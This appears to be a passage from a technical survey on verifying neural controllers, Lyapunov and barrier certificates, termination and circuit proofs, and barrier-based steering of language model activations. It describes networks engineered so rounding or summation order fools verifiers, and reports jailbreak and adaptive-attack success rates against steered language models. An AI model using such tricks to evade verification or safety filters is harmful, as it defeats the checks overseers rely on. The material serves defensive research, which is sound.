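A rounding error in a controller acts as a small disturbance to the control, so the margin for bounded disturbances can cover it. In the running example, an error of one millionth moves the edge of the envelope from 1 to 0.9999995.

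But a network can make the error much larger. With the control $u=-0.4x$, the envelope of the running example reaches 1.183. A controller could compute the same control as

$$u=(10^7-0.4x)-10^7.$$

This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic can represent only whole numbers near ten million. The bracket therefore rounds to $10^7$ whenever $|x|<1.25$, which makes the control zero. At $x=1.1$ the state should move inwards at a rate of 0.209, but it moves outwards at 0.231. A verifier that uses 64-bit arithmetic, where the error is about a billionth, would pass this controller.

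Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit such differences. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier an extra neuron that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The rest of the network uses this result to flip its answers in one of the two formats, so its accuracy is 98.11% in one and 0.11% in the other. Other versions depend on the order in which numbers are added. On the same graphics card and software, one of these had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

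They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. No configuration detected the network that reacts to precision. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-dependent networks, four detected the next one, and none detected the hardest. The hardest network adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a huge number. The sum is 512 in that order, but 0 if the huge number comes first. None of the environments they tried used the harmful order, though the proof doesn't exclude it. Verifying with exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof would still be about the exact network rather than the deployed one. Bound propagation gives a valid guarantee if it follows the precision and order of the deployed network, which requires that the order never varies.

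These tests used image classifiers, not Lyapunov functions or barriers. For a Lyapunov certificate, only the controller's rounding matters, since no machine has to evaluate $V$ during operation. A safety filter evaluates its barrier at every step, so rounding in the barrier and its slopes matters too.

### Rounding in the verifier

The verifier's own arithmetic can also go wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives a toy case for a published certifier meant to guarantee that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. The certifier computes the network's sensitivity $L$, which is how fast the gap between two outputs can change as the input changes. It passes an input if the gap exceeds $L$ times the size of the allowed change.

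The toy network has two weights, about $+1.2\times10^{-38}$ and $-1.2\times10^{-38}$, and its answer depends only on the input's sign. At an input of 0, an arbitrarily small change can flip the answer. The true sensitivity is about $2.4\times10^{-38}$, but the certifier computed $L=0$, probably because it squares the weights and $10^{-76}$ is too small for the 32-bit format. It therefore certified every output against input changes of any size.

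*Outward rounding* prevents rounding errors from letting a wrong certificate pass. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses it for contraction metrics, which are certificates that prove that trajectories approach one another. Its method may use ordinary arithmetic to reject a candidate, but it accepts one only using an outward-rounded bound, and it treats an overflow as a failure.

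### The neighbourhood of the target

Proofs that a Lyapunov function decreases leave out a small region around the target. A solver with a tolerance δ, such as dReal, has to leave out a larger region because it can't confirm a decrease slower than δ.

The shape of $V$ determines how small the tolerance must be. In the running example, $V=x^2$ falls at a rate of about $2x^2$ near the target, so a proof down to a radius of $10^{-4}$ needs a tolerance below $2\times10^{-8}$. With $V=|x|$, the rate is about $|x|$, and a tolerance of just under $10^{-4}$ is enough. This fits the radii that Yarbrough and colleagues report. LyZNet and FOSSIL, which both use dReal, reach about $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$, while Hyperlyve, whose certificates consist of flat pieces, reaches $10^{-6}$. For a pendulum's angle in radians, $10^{-2}$ is about half a degree.

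Inside the excluded region the system may not settle at the target at all. Take

$$\dot x=0.0001\,x-x^3.$$

The target, $x=0$, repels the state, which settles at 0.01 or −0.01. But $V=|x|$ decreases wherever $|x|>0.01$, so a check passes if it skips every point within a slightly larger radius of the target. A check that skips only the points within $10^{-4}$ finds that $V$ increases between that radius and 0.01.

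The proof still guarantees that the state enters the excluded ball. The state may leave the ball again, but it stays inside the smallest level set of $V$ that contains the ball, provided this set lies in the checked domain. This set can be much larger than the ball. For $V=x_1^2+100x_2^2$ and a ball of radius 0.01, it extends to $x_1=0.1$.

A quadratic function can often close the gap. Suppose the dynamics near the target are $Ax$ plus a remainder no larger than $K\|x\|^2$, and the linear part is stable. Then there is a matrix $P$ for which $x^\top Px$ falls at the rate $\|x\|^2$ under the linear part alone. The remainder can change that rate by at most $2\|P\|K\|x\|^3$, so the function still falls wherever

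$$0<\|x\|<\frac{1}{2\,\|P\|\,K}.$$

If a level set of this function lies inside that radius and contains the set where the neural proof ends, the two proofs together show that the state converges to the target. In the running example, $P=\tfrac12$, $K=1$ and the radius is 1, so nothing remains unchecked. The argument needs dynamics that are smooth at the target, so it doesn't apply to a ReLU controller with a kink there.

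### When $V$ is only known not to rise

If a proof shows only that $V$ never rises, not that it keeps falling, the state may circle forever. For example, a frictionless pendulum's energy stays constant, and it never comes to rest.

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that $V$ strictly decreases inside each of its flat pieces, but only that it doesn't rise on the boundaries between them. They still conclude *asymptotic stability*, meaning that a state that starts near the target stays near it and converges to it. They argue that a trajectory that never converged would have to run along the boundaries at a constant value of $V$, which smooth dynamics can't do because such a path has corners.

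This works with two state variables but not with three, where a boundary can be a flat surface with room for a smooth loop. Let $m$ be the largest of $|x_1|$, $|x_2|$ and $|x_3|$, and let $V=m+\max(0,m-2)$. The slope of $V$ changes at $m=2$, so the square $x_3=2$ is a boundary between pieces. Near the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ on that square, let

$$\dot x_1=-x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1,\qquad \dot x_3=-(x_3-2)^2-(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)^2.$$

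$V$ decreases at every nearby state off the circle, and farther away the dynamics can blend smoothly into $\dot x=-x$. The theorem's conditions all hold, but a state that starts on the circle stays on it forever.

The gap is in the written proof and probably not in Hyperlyve's results. The program accepts a piece only if it finds a negative upper bound on $\dot V$ that holds on the whole piece, including its sides. On the pieces that touch the circle, the largest value of $\dot V$ is zero, so the program could not accept them.

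### Bugs in verifiers

Developers usually check a verifier by comparing its answers with those of other verifiers. This fails when one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from the 2023 competition, where Marabou reported proofs for every question in one benchmark, but it later turned out that an external solver had caused errors.

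They therefore built questions with known answers. They trained 26 networks to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and the right answer nearby, so that the gradient searches that verifiers run first would not find the planted errors. They also included questions without planted errors, so that developers could not assume every question has a counterexample. The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. All three are leading tools, and several certificate methods in earlier sections use alpha-beta-CROWN. The benchmark again tests classifiers, but a bug in the bound calculations could affect certificates too.

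The annual competition has since included these questions. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every question in its SoundnessBench set has a counterexample, so a tool that claims to prove one probably has a bug. The organisers don't know the right answer to most other questions. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof is penalised only if somebody finds a counterexample.

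Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions had a tolerance for counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output misses the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't count against a tool that reports a proof.

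Tobler and colleagues found two very simple bugs in the certifier from the toy case. In one, a constant of $10^{-9}$, added to avoid division by zero, made the certifier underestimate the sensitivity of layers with small weights. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported correct and robust answers for 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but the team found misleading changes for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The other bug made it certify any output whose entries were all tied.

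A certificate's shape can also cause errors in the program that checks it. The kinks of a ReLU Lyapunov function naturally meet at the target, but many programs that list a network's pieces assume that only a few kinks meet at any point. Yarbrough and colleagues report that one such program, RPM, gives incorrect results for these networks. Hyperlyve skips any piece thinner than a small tolerance, to avoid pieces with no volume, but the proof that it finds every piece doesn't account for this tolerance.

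### Reducing what has to be trusted

A guarantee's *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. A verifier with thousands of lines of code makes that base large. If the verifier also writes out its proof, a small program can check it, and only that program has to be correct.

In the running example, the search from 0.1 to 0.9 evaluated nine intervals, but the proof consists of only the five that passed. A checker has to confirm that these join up without gaps and that $-a+b^3$ is negative on each, using exact fractions. On the last interval it equals $-0.8+0.729=-71/1000$. The checker needs no search, no graphics card and no rounding, and a bug in the search can't make it accept a false proof. Real networks need much longer proofs, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing approach works with only one verifier.

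Another option is to prove the verifier correct. Tobler and colleagues rewrote the robustness certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a program against its specification. The new version computes with exact fractions and approaches the sensitivity from above, so stopping early can make the answer too cautious but cannot make it false. On handwritten digits it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. The sensitivity calculation took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for one that classifies colour photographs. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts.

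This certifier can still be wrong about networks that round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false guarantees for all three networks in the original tests, but only for input changes between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. For changes of the usual size, the search found none among the test images. Murray then added a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect afterwards, much like the ten-million controller above. Accuracy on digits barely changed, but 24 of the 9,549 certified digit images now had a false guarantee, as did 7.9% of the certified colour photographs.

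Rounding is mostly harmless in networks that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker who controls the weights can make it harmful. Murray bounds the rounding error separately and requires a correspondingly larger gap between the outputs. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier that runs is an unverified Python program.

Checking the deployed code directly would remove the difference between the network and its implementation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. One test used the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls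 from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.9374999 at 15.000003. Proofs that rely on a network being monotone could fail in the same way, but only where the margin is that small.

### A drug-dosing proof in two parts

Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step, and they can handle infinite time and nonlinear formulas. Network verifiers can handle thousands of weights. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, combine the two for a neural controller that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its inputs are the concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it chooses a dose every 12 hours. The proof has four steps:

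1. **Model one dose.** After a dose $D$, the drug's concentration in the blood is
$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_et}-e^{-k_at}\right),$$
where $k_a$ and $k_e$ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V_d$ is a volume. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The total is the sum over all doses.
2. **Find a condition on the network.** For a given patient, the peak is a constant $\kappa$ times the dose. If the concentration is $c$ and the network chooses the dose $f(c)$, it is enough that $c+\kappa f(c)\le C_{\text{safe}}$. With a limit of 20 and a current concentration of 15, the next dose may add at most 5. The condition is linear in $c$ and the dose, so a network verifier can check it.
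3. **Prove that the condition is enough.** The proof assistant Rocq checks this by induction. Doses are far enough apart for each one to peak before the next, so when a new dose arrives, the contributions of all earlier doses are falling. The total can then never exceed $c+\kappa f(c)$ before the following dose, and the argument repeats forever.
4. **Check the network.** A specification language called Vehicle translates the condition into queries for Marabou and into a matching statement for Rocq. Marabou checks it for every permitted input, such as ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg.

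In the step from Vehicle to Marabou, Vehicle uses upper and lower bounds for the exponentials in the constant $\kappa$, because they may have no exact decimal value. Rocq has to confirm these bounds. Marabou also can't handle strict inequalities in its queries, so Sirman and colleagues proved a condition with $<$ in place of $\le$, up to 99% of the safe limit. Above 99%, they proved only that the dose is below a tiny amount, and the proof counts such a dose as zero. The dosing system would therefore have to withhold doses that small.

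Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. SoundnessBench found errors in Marabou and other tools. Sirman and colleagues want future versions to give Rocq a full proof that it can check. The theorem also concerns exact numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

The theorem also covers less than its description suggests, because its total counts only the doses that the controller gave. Any vancomycin already in the patient's blood determines the first dose but is missing from the total. The same induction would work if the total included this leftover drug, since it only declines.

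## Can the method be used on software and language models?

The method can be used on software. A program's code or a digital circuit's design determines every possible next state, so proofs about software largely avoid the gap between model and reality that limits proofs about drones and cars. For language models, researchers have trained barriers on a model's internal activations and used them to correct the model while it writes. These barriers make harmful output much rarer in tests, but the proofs concern a score computed from the activations, and nobody has proved that the resulting text is harmless.

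### Proving that a program ends

A *ranking function* does for a program what a Lyapunov function does for a physical system. It is a number computed from the program's variables that never goes below zero and falls by at least a fixed amount, say 1, on every pass through a loop. A loop with such a function must stop, and the starting value limits the number of passes. Because the minimum decrease stays the same throughout, the proof has no gap like the one at a Lyapunov function's target.

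Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, trained small ReLU networks as ranking functions. One of their examples is this loop, whose three variables can start at any whole numbers:

```
while (x < y || x < z) { x++; }
```

The loop adds 1 to $x$ as long as $x$ is below $y$ or below $z$. The sum $y+z-x$ falls by 1 on every pass, but it has no lower limit, because $y$ can start at any negative number. No other weighted sum of the variables works either, but a network with two neurons does:

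$$f=\max(0,\,y-x)+\max(0,\,z-x).$$

On every pass at least one of the two differences is positive and falls by 1, and the other term can't rise. From $x=5$, $y=-3$ and $z=10$, $f$ takes the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the loop ends.

The tool trains the network on up to a thousand sample runs, then uses an SMT solver to check whether $f$ falls for every value of the variables. With seven neurons, it proved on average 84 of 110 standard problems, while the established tools AProVE and Ultimate proved 98 and 95. The researchers also wrote 14 problems with "or" conditions and nonlinear conditions like those that existing tools find hard. The new tool proved 13 of these, AProVE three and Ultimate one.

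Random runs can miss the behaviour that matters. For example, a loop that replaces $x$ with $10-2x$ as long as $x$ is positive makes more than one pass only if $x$ starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the training data may contain almost no examples of a second pass.

The solver also considers values that the program never reaches. For a loop that adds 1 to $x$ while $x^3<y$, the tool found $\max(0,y-x)$, which works if $x$ starts at zero or above. At $x=-5$ and $y=-100$, the loop makes one more pass while the function stays at 0 instead of decreasing. The proof therefore needs the fact that $x$ is never negative, which is an *invariant*, the software version of an invariant set. The 2021 tool guessed invariants with a simple rule.

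### Circuits that never stop

A circuit runs for as long as it has power, so it is useful to check whether it keeps doing what it should. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) use the example of a buffer that repeatedly fills up to 7 packets and then empties to 0. The buffer must keep returning to both the full and the empty state forever.

The method combines the circuit with an automaton, a small machine that looks for runs that break the requirement. At any step, the automaton may enter a state that it can keep only while the buffer is not full. A run breaks the "full" half of the requirement if the automaton can stay there forever. To rule this out, the ranking function has to fall at every step that the automaton spends in that state. With $c$ packets in the buffer, the trained network computes

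$$V=8-c\ \text{ while filling},\qquad V=8+c\ \text{ while emptying}.$$

Just after the buffer has been full, $c$ is 6 and $V$ is 14. $V$ then falls by 1 per step, reaching 8 when the buffer is empty and 1 when it is full again. The automaton therefore can't stay for more than 14 steps. A similar function covers the "empty" half.

After training, the program rounds the network's weights to fixed-point numbers, so the network uses the same kind of integer arithmetic as the circuit. An SMT solver then searches all states for a clock cycle in which the rounded network breaks the condition. Rounding can't invalidate this proof, because the solver checks the rounded network.

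The test set had 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with a five-hour limit per task. Networks with hidden layers of just 8 and 5 neurons solved 180 tasks. The best commercial tool solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The neural method failed on all ten tasks for one design, a VGA display controller, because training got stuck. On a serial transmitter, the neural method took minutes, while the other tools finished in under a second. For nearly all tasks, checking took longer than training.

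In December 2025, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, extended the method to requirements that something bad never happens. One network now provides both the ranking function and the invariant. The states with $V\le\kappa$, for a trained threshold $\kappa$, form the invariant, and the solver checks that

$$V(s_0)\le\kappa \ \text{ at every initial state},\qquad V(s)\le\kappa\ \Rightarrow\ V(s')\le V(s)-F(s)\ \text{ for every step } s\to s',$$

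where $F(s)$ is 1 in the automaton's marked states, which a violating run visits forever, and 0 elsewhere. This is the either-or condition from Lyapunov verification again.

The method replaces gradient descent with a mixed-integer solver that finds the weights directly. It starts with a linear function for each automaton state and adds neurons only when that fails. Linear functions alone solved 48% of the tasks, and the full method solved 87%.

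| Requirement | Tasks | Giacobbe and colleagues (2025) | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something bad never happens | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Something good happens | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

The neural method does better than the other tools when the proof needs a ranking function, and slightly worse when it needs only an invariant. The developers of those tools have worked on finding invariants for decades. The comparison left out the commercial tool from 2024. The circuits are textbook designs, and the method can't yet handle procedure calls, dynamic data structures or variable-length arrays, which most ordinary software uses.

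### A barrier inside a language model

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, treat the activations at one layer as the state of a system and train a barrier on them. Their method, BarrierSteer, has three steps:

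1. **Collect labelled activations.** The researchers run the model on prompts, including attacks from nine known methods, and record the activations at layer 20 for every token of each answer. People or automated classifiers label each answer safe or unsafe, and every token inherits the label of its answer. A harmless opening phrase therefore counts as unsafe if the answer turns harmful later.
2. **Train the barrier.** A five-layer network $h$ learns to be at least zero on safe activations and below zero on unsafe ones. With several barriers, an unsafe activation has to violate at least one of them.
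3. **Correct the activations.** When a new activation $x_t$ violates the barrier condition, a safety filter changes it before the model continues.

The filter treats the change from one token to the next, $x_t-x_{t-1}$, as the core's requested control. It finds the nearest control $u$ with $\nabla h(x_t)\cdot u\ge-\alpha\,h(x_t)$ and replaces $x_t$ with $x_{t-1}+u$. Suppose $h$ is linear with slope 1, was 0.2 at the previous token, and would fall to −0.3 at the model's next activation. With the default $\alpha=0.01$, the filter requires a rise of 0.003, so it moves the activation to where $h$ is 0.203. An exact formula gives this control in 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, while an earlier method that searches for each correction by gradient descent takes at least 140 milliseconds.

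The researchers tested the filter on 80 kinds of harmful request that were not in the training data. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The adaptive attack, a tenth method that they kept out of training, optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge score | Maths score |
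|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

With the method, known attacks almost stop working and the models' general knowledge scores hardly change. Qwen2's maths score fell by almost half, though Tran and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the models' usefulness. Steering ten times more weakly didn't restore the score, and three other steering methods caused a similar drop, so the strength of the correction is probably not the cause. Steering Qwen2 more strongly, with $\alpha$ raised to 1, cut the adaptive attack's success to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts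 and its general knowledge score fell to 38%.

Barriers can also be combined. The researchers trained one for each of 14 categories of harm, again on Qwen2. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, so it also helped with categories it was not trained on. All 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

The adaptive attack matters more for safety than the known ones because an attacker looks for activations that the barrier misjudges, however rare. In the same way, a badly behaved core can drive a machine to the small part of the boundary where its barrier is invalid. On Gemma, no known attack succeeded, but the adaptive one worked about half the time, and the result varied widely between training runs.

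### What the correction proves

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected step satisfies the barrier inequality and that the set $h\ge0$ is locally invariant if activations change as they assume. They state that the guarantee depends on the barrier capturing the intended safety property.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the filter can move the activations in any direction by any amount, written $\dot x=u$ with no limit on $u$. Under that assumption, every smooth function whose slope is never zero is a valid control barrier function, whatever it measures. In the running example, $1.20-|x|$ failed because the control was too weak to keep $|x|$ at or below 1.20. That kind of failure can't happen here, so meeting the condition gives no information about the language model.

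The real activations also don't continue from the corrected point. In a transformer, the layer-20 activation for the next token is computed from the layers below, which a correction at layer 20 does not change. The correction can affect that activation only by changing which token the model writes. So the filter has to correct the activation again for each token, and the proof covers one step at a time.

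### A filter that keeps its distance

Singh, Singh and colleagues use more realistic dynamics in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (October 2026). They model a transformer as a continuous-time system, with depth as time, and keep its attention and feedforward parts in the equations. The filter acts on the first token, while a toxicity score $h_0$ applies to the last one. The barrier is $h=\gamma-h_0$, where $\gamma$ is the highest permitted toxicity.

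An ordinary barrier allows the state to come as close to $h=0$ as it likes. Singh and colleagues want it to stay above a margin $\varepsilon$, so they use a function that becomes infinite there:

$$V(h)=\ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

With a margin of $\varepsilon=0.1$, $V$ is 0.41 at $h=0.3$, 2.4 at $h=0.11$ and 4.6 at $h=0.101$. If $V$ stays finite, $h$ can't reach the margin. The filter makes $V$ fall whenever $h$ is below a target level, here 0.3. It can't make $V$ fall everywhere, because toxicity is never negative, so $h$ never exceeds $\gamma$.

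The proof needs a smooth toxicity score, an unlimited control, and a check of the model's weights in the region where the system operates. The proof no longer applies once the state leaves that region.

Singh and colleagues tested their filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, in which each token is a point on a circle. They define "toxicity" as one minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a chosen safe direction, so the limit of $\gamma=0.5$ corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and the margin to 53. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an earlier barrier filter. No run crossed the limit, but 1.3% crossed the margin, which the theorem rules out. The researchers suspect the simulation's discrete time steps, since the theorem assumes continuous control. Their filter also used 56 times as much control effort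 as the earlier one. When an adversary disturbed the control by up to 0.1, 42% of runs crossed the margin and 18% crossed the limit. The researchers claim nothing about deployed language models.

### From the score to the meaning

Even a perfect proof about $h$ would only be a proof about a classifier's output. Research on image and robot-motion generators shows why this matters. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) describes a filter for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a motion in many small steps. The filter's barrier starts loose enough to contain the noise and tightens until only permitted results remain.

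The method works when a formula defines what is permitted. For a robot arm that pushes a block, the formula limited how sharply the planned path could bend. Filtering the model's output reduced violations of this limit from an average of 14 per episode to zero, with the same score on the task.

The researchers then tried learned classifiers as barriers for requirements about meaning, such as keeping inappropriate content out of images. Several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence, so the barrier condition already held and the filter did nothing. The theorem was still true, because it guarantees only that $h\ge0$ at the end. Gadginmath and colleagues advise treating the method as a way to enforce a stated constraint, "not as a substitute for specifying what safety means."

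They also found that a guarantee on one representation can fail to hold after conversion to another. Some image generators work on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. Steering the compressed version moved the decoded image closer to the requirement but did not meet it exactly, because the decoder distorts the boundary. The problem is harder for a barrier on a language model's activations, because the remaining layers and a random choice of token come between the activations and the text.

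The labels are another source of error. In BarrierSteer, an automated classifier scores the final answers, and automated classifiers may also supply the training labels. If the classifiers make the same mistakes, the barrier learns them and the test doesn't reveal them. Harm can also depend on facts outside the text. For example, identical instructions for disabling an alarm can help its owner or a burglar.

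### What a full analogue would need

A proof like the ones for circuits would need a model of everything that affects the system's next state. The language model's weights and arithmetic are known exactly, and a proof can allow for every token it might pick. But the next state also depends on what users reply and, if the model can use tools, on what its actions do to files, accounts and people. A proof can allow for any reply, just as a circuit proof allows for any input, but it then covers only requirements that hold whatever happens outside the model, such as a limit on the size of a payment.

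Applying the method to a language model would also require a definition of the unsafe set. Circuit designers write their requirements in a formal logic, and a drone's obstacles have coordinates. For harmful text we have only labeled examples, so there is no formal definition for a verifier to check a learned boundary against.

Finally, it would need a verifier that can handle networks of this size. The largest barrier that Vertovec and colleagues checked over a whole state space has about 66,000 weights. The language models in the BarrierSteer tests have 1.5 billion to 9 billion weights, roughly 23,000 to 136,000 times as many. Verifiers can handle image classifiers with up to 19 convolutional layers, but only for small changes to one image at a time. The number of variables is an even bigger obstacle. Proved envelopes for single machines cover at most about six variables, while the activations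 for one token contain more than a thousand numbers. Halving each number's range once would give over $10^{300}$ boxes.

Checking only the barrier network would be much easier but would not help, because almost any barrier passes a check that leaves out the language model.

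## Does a proved neural envelope end the split between verified wrapper and unverified core?

A proved neural envelope ends the split only if the proof covers the core itself, and then only for the property proved. The Simplex architecture divides a system into a simple part that engineers have verified and a complex part that they haven't. A proved envelope puts a neural network on the verified side, which was not part of the original design.

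### Three places for a proved network

The running example with a control of at most 0.5, $\dot x=-x+x^3+u$, has room for a proved network in three places.

In a *closed-loop certificate*, the proof covers one trained controller. For example, with the controller $u=-0.4x$ and $V=|x|$, $V$ falls wherever $0<|x|<1.183$, so the controller brings the system to its target from all of these states. Nobody needs to compute $V$ again once the controller is running.

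In a *neural filter*, the network is a control barrier function, such as $1.19-|x|$. The proof covers the barrier but not the core, so the filter works with any core.

In a *neural fallback*, the proof covers a backup controller. The unverified core may do anything until its next command would take the state outside the proved envelope, and then a switch hands control to the backup. Suppose the backup is $u=-0.4x$ and its envelope is $|x|\le1.18$. If the core always pushes outwards and the computer checks every 0.01 units of time, the switch happens at about $|x|=1.17$.

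| | Closed-loop certificate | Neural filter | Neural fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parts | The controller and its certificate | The barrier, and usually the core | The fallback and its certificate, and usually the core |
| Proved statement | This controller keeps the system in the envelope, or brings it to the target | At every state in the envelope, some allowed control satisfies the barrier condition | The fallback keeps the system in its envelope |
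| Running during operation | The controller | The core, the barrier network, its slopes and an optimiser, at every step | The core, the switch and the fallback's certificate at every step, and the fallback after a switch |
| Trusted base | Equations, state estimate, verifier, controller code | Equations, state estimate, verifier, barrier code, optimiser, time limit per step | Equations, state estimate, verifier, certificate code, switch, fallback code |
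| New proof after retraining the core | All of it | None | None |
| New proof after retraining the envelope | All of it | All of it | All of it |

The main drawback of a closed-loop certificate is that retraining the controller can invalidate it. If another round of training turns the controller into $u=-0.3x$, the true envelope shrinks to 1.140, and the old claim about states up to 1.18 becomes false. Ordinary training changes every weight, so the verifier has to check every box again. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this work when a controller moves to a new environment. The method repairs the controller and the certificate locally, verifies the result once, and reuses both in all later runs.

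Separating the part of the proof that contains the dynamics from the part that contains the network also saves work. Sirman and colleagues describe VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and co-authors that starts from an envelope already proved safe in a proof assistant. The method derives a requirement on the controller's outputs from the envelope, and any network that meets the requirement inherits the guarantee for unlimited time. In the running example, the barrier $1.19-|x|$ with $\alpha=1$ requires $u\le1.19-x^3$ for positive $x$. The controller $u=-0.42x$ meets this at every state up to 1.19 and needs no filter, while $u=-0.4x$ violates it just before the edge, at about 1.185. After retraining, only this comparison, which contains no equations of motion, has to be repeated. The vancomycin proof has the same structure, so a retrained dosing network would need a new run of Marabou but no new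 induction.

### The case that the split disappears

Engineers put a wrapper around a learned core because they can't predict what the core will do in states its training didn't cover. A closed-loop certificate removes this reason, because the proof covers the network's own outputs in every state in the envelope, including states that training never visited. Dawson and colleagues describe the training as a simultaneous search for a policy and a certificate that proves the policy sound. In the vancomycin system, the theorem is about the doses the network outputs, which reach the patient without passing through a filter.

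A certificate also helps detect changes in the core. Yu and colleagues point out that a monitor without a certificate can detect only failures that show up in a finite run. A failure to settle never does, because the system might still settle later. A monitor with the certificate can detect a rise in $V$ in a single step and report that the controller no longer matches its proof, possibly before any harm occurs.

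This argument fits only the first column of the table. With a filter or a fallback, the core is deliberately left unverified so that engineers can replace it without a new proof. Even in the first column, the split returns with each round of training and lasts until the verifier finishes.

The argument also requires a core that a verifier can handle. A network that interprets camera images or spoken instructions is far too large. For their robots, Corsi and colleagues verified a small network that picks the action but not the large model that feeds it, so the split remained, now between two parts of the core.

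### The case that the line moves

Perhaps the important distinction is between parts that somebody has checked and parts that nobody has, whether they were learned or written by hand. Computer science has two well-developed versions of this idea.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a witness with each answer, so that the user can easily check the answer. Its first example is a program that decides whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that every line joins points of different colours. If the answer is yes, the program returns a colouring. If the answer is no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which can't be coloured this way. If the witness passes the check, the answer is right even if the program has bugs or its algorithm is wrong.

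Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a paper from 1997, applied a similar idea to programs from untrusted sources. It works as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy.
2. The author of a program sends the machine code together with a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The receiver computes from the code the exact statement that must be true, and a short program checks that the proof establishes it.
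4. The code then runs as often as the receiver likes, with no further checks.

If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. For code with loops, the author must also supply loop invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through the loop. The receiver doesn't have to trust these either, because the proof must establish them.

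A neural Lyapunov function or barrier is like a loop invariant from an untrusted author, because training produces a candidate and a separate check proves it. The table supports this comparison, since its row of trusted bases contains no training data, loss function or training program. A network trained on corrupted data gets the same guarantee as an expert's formula if both pass the same check. The comparison fits all three columns. In a neural fallback, the core and the fallback could even be networks of the same size and type, differing only in that the fallback has a proof.

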